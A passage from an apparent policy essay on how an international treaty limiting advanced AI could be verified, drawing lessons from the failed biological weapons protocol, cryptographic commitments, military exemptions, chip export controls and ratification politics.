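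The restriction on conversations would be especially damaging in a treaty. Interviews and whistleblowing are among the few verification methods that are nearly ready, and neither works well if the inspected company chooses who may talk.

These arrangements show, as the trial visits of the 1990s did, that a company can survive letting critics in, but they don't show that it could admit a rival country's inspectors. A reader of METR's report has to trust METR, and a Chinese official has little reason to trust an American nonprofit that couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic also wouldn't let six engineers chosen by the Chinese government use its tools freely.

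### Proving a fact without showing the data

Cryptography and secure hardware might let inspectors confirm a fact without learning the secret behind it.

One of the simplest tools is a cryptographic commitment. A company runs its training records through a standard function that turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Inspectors keep the hash, which reveals essentially nothing about the file if the file is large and unpredictable. If the company later alters its records, they will no longer match the hash.

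The company can also commit to a record in pieces. It hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash is left. With a million pieces, an inspector can check any one of them using about 20 extra hashes, without seeing the others. If the company has falsified 1 per cent of the pieces, an inspector who picks 300 at random, or 0.03 per cent of the record, has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false piece.

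But a commitment shows only that nobody has changed the record since. To check whether the record was true to begin with, inspectors would have to repeat some of the declared training, and doing that on their own computers would give them the company's methods. They could instead use a jointly secured computer of the kind that Baker and colleagues propose. The company would supply the data, the inspectors would supply a test that the company had read, and the machine would output only whether the record passed. A field test that detects only anthrax limits what inspectors learn in the same way.

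Some chips already offer a version of this, called confidential computing. The chip keeps data encrypted while a program uses it and signs a statement identifying the program. But inspectors must then trust whoever designed the chip and made its signing key, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems. A third approach, the zero-knowledge proof, shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. It needs far more computing than the original calculation, so it can't yet be used for a large training run.

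Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the secret measurements. The hosts needed assurance that the device leaked nothing, while the inspectors had to be sure it hadn't been rigged. The three parties never put it into routine use. AI inspections would face the same difficulty, and would also need a limit on the number of tests, because an inspector could learn a lot about a model from a thousand well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

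Even so, these methods could protect secrets better than sampling does in biology, because a sample from a fermenter contains the whole organism, while a machine can test a model and release only a one-word result. The methods can't detect a model that the company never submitted, and Baker and colleagues warn that many of the devices their scheme would need have yet to be built or stress-tested.

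But they might solve only the smaller problem, since the United States may have rejected the biological protocol more to protect secret defence projects than to protect trade secrets.

### Military and intelligence work

Governments use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and look for weaknesses in computer networks. They also test whether models could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. Those tests are the AI counterpart of biological threat assessment. A government needs the results to prepare its defences, but a rival could use them to learn which weapons or attacks would work.

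Most existing AI agreements exclude military work. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 covers only non-military uses. Where governments have addressed military AI, they have mostly made promises that nobody checks. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

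Researchers' proposals are often broader. Baker and colleagues, for instance, include military limits among the rules that their methods could verify.

An exemption does little harm in an agreement about consumer protection, but it could ruin one that limits powerful models. Suppose a country has five million advanced chips and exempts the 2 per cent that belong to its armed forces. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100 chip, a training run on those 100,000 chips could exceed even the highest of the four proposed training limits in about ten months. The country could do this forbidden work in a data centre that inspectors had agreed not to enter, so it wouldn't have to hide one. The biological protocol had a smaller gap of this kind, because governments could have left some defence laboratories undeclared.

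AI negotiators could let each country keep a fixed number of chips that nobody inspects, an option that biology did not offer. With 5,000 such chips, a government would need about 16 years to exceed the highest limit but only two months to exceed a limit of 10^25 operations, so the allowance would suit only an agreement about the largest models. It would be easier to police than Russia's proposed limits on germs, because chips don't multiply. Inspectors could count the chips on delivery and compare the power supply of the building that houses them with what that many chips need. Negotiators would have to lower the allowance whenever faster chips replaced the old ones.

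Armed forces have accepted inspectors before. Wasil and colleagues describe how the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons let American and Soviet inspectors stay permanently at certain sites and look inside any vehicle or container big enough to hold an item limited by the treaty. The inspectors needed to know how many missiles there were, but much less about how they worked. Counting chips in a closed building would require similarly limited openness.

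A government might refuse to disclose the size and location of a secret computing centre, because the size shows how much its owner relies on AI and the location would be useful to an enemy. American law already lets the president refuse an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if it might threaten national security. Experience with biological weapons suggests that if negotiators don't settle what defence agencies must declare, those agencies will probably write their own exemption, and other countries will suspect that it hides violations.

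### Chips as the price of inspection

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that American controls on high-end chips applied to more than a dozen countries and affected harmless uses as well as military ones.

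China also has export controls. In August 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user of an app sees, to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. This gave the Chinese government a say over any sale of TikTok, a video app whose Chinese owner was under American pressure to sell the app's American business.

An AI agreement would start without an equivalent of Article X, so no country could accuse exporters of breaking an old promise. Countries that can't buy the best chips would still probably ask for a similar one. Chinese premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and a government that believes this is unlikely to open its data centres to inspection without getting something in return. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation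 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons both help members use nuclear technology and chemistry for peaceful purposes, and they recommend that an AI agreement share benefits to attract countries.

The bargain could be easier to design than the one over fermenters, because the exported goods can themselves be monitored. An exporter could sell chips on condition that they stay in a declared data centre with meters and network taps. The buyer would get computing power, and the seller would get information about its use. Baker and colleagues suggest that such verification could replace some bans on exports to whole countries and increase American companies' sales. Under the protocol negotiated in the Ad Hoc Group, by contrast, a good inspection report would not have entitled the Indian vaccine company to anything.

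However, a buyer can expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Exporters could reduce this risk by renting out computing power from data centres in their own countries, because they could then cut off a customer that broke the rules. But the possibility of being cut off would hardly reassure a country worried about depending on the United States.

The Australia Group's members wanted to stop weapons programmes, but the American chip controls may also be meant to keep the United States ahead of China. Proof that a Chinese data centre is doing only peaceful work would serve the first aim but not the second. Negotiators should therefore find out early whether the United States would relax any control in return for inspections. If it wouldn't, the biological talks suggest that promises of general cooperation would not be enough.

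### How to negotiate

The protocol's failure suggests that negotiators should test inspections before drafting, involve companies early, decide what verification is for, avoid giving every state a veto, and make sure of ratification at home. But one failed treaty is weak evidence for these recommendations. The talks had many faults at once, and the Bush administration might have rejected even a much better text. Comparison with other agreements helps a little, especially with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which many of the same governments had just concluded.

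The case for trial inspections is fairly good. While the chemical weapons treaty was being negotiated, more than a dozen governments practised inspections at their own chemical plants, and Britain also practised at military sites. The results helped negotiators work out how to protect secrets. Governments also ran a dozen encouraging trials of visits to biological facilities, but the protocol still failed. The United States, which eventually rejected it, had reported no trials. Trials are therefore most useful in the countries most likely to reject an agreement.

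METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. This was a start, but all four companies had volunteered and none was Chinese. A better rehearsal for a treaty would put American inspectors in a Chinese data centre and Chinese inspectors in an American one. It would use harmless models, and one team on each side would try to hide a training run. Trials take time, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months, but they can run alongside the early talks.

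The chemical treaty is also evidence for involving companies early. The main American chemical industry association advised the negotiators and later urged the Senate to approve the treaty. American drug companies were far less involved in the biological talks, and European companies, which worked more closely with their governments, were more favourable. But companies that help write the rules may weaken them, as American industry did by opposing sampling. This risk is greater in AI because there is so little independent expertise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled way of funding them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up the field. Governments that want inspectors who don't depend on the inspected companies will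 have to pay for them. They should ask companies how to protect trade secrets, but decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

The third piece of advice, to settle the purpose of verification, comes most directly from the biological talks. The 1994 mandate left unclear whether the protocol was meant to catch violators, so Mahley could attack it for failing to do so and its supporters could answer that this was never its purpose. AI negotiators could be much more exact. They might agree, for example, that inspectors should have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run above 10^27 operations within three months. Engineers could then judge whether a given set of instruments met that standard. Baker and colleagues point out that this would still leave open whether the rule itself makes anyone safer, since a model trained below the limit may be dangerous.

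However, a vague mandate can help negotiations start. If the members had insisted on an agreed purpose in 1994, they might never have begun, and Washington's position might have stayed unclear for years. For an AI agreement, not starting would arguably be better than spending six years on a draft, because the technology could outgrow the draft before anyone signed it.

The case against vetoes is weaker than it looks. The consensus rule badly slowed the Ad Hoc Group and is now slowing its successor. Wasil and colleagues also report accusations that Russia has used it to block updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates exports of arms and dual-use goods. But governments also negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus, and it succeeded. When India blocked the nuclear test ban in Geneva in 1996, the ban's supporters took the text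 to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Thirty years later, the ban is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it and several have not.

An agreement to limit advanced AI would mean little without the United States and China. Either could stay out, so each will have a veto over the text whatever the formal rules are. Negotiators can still avoid giving any country a veto over every later decision. START's joint commission worked by consensus, but neither side needed its approval for each inspection, because the treaty had already granted the right to inspect. An AI agreement could likewise grant a fixed number of inspections each year, and could let technical experts update the list of monitored chips unless a large majority objected. A country could refuse entry anyway, as Russia did when it halted inspections under New START in 2022.

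The advice on ratification has the least support from the biological case, because the protocol never got that far, so the evidence comes from other agreements. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided a ratification vote because President Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Wasil and colleagues note that Iran at first continued to comply, according to reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

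A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so an American administration would have to win over some of its opponents. One way is to involve them early, as when a group of senators from both parties followed the arms talks with the Soviet Union in person from 1985. The Senate later approved the resulting treaties. But senators may ask for changes that weaken a treaty. They approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, five days before it came into force, on conditions that included a ban on sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad. An AI treaty might likewise win its last few votes by exempting the military data centres that other countries most want to inspect.
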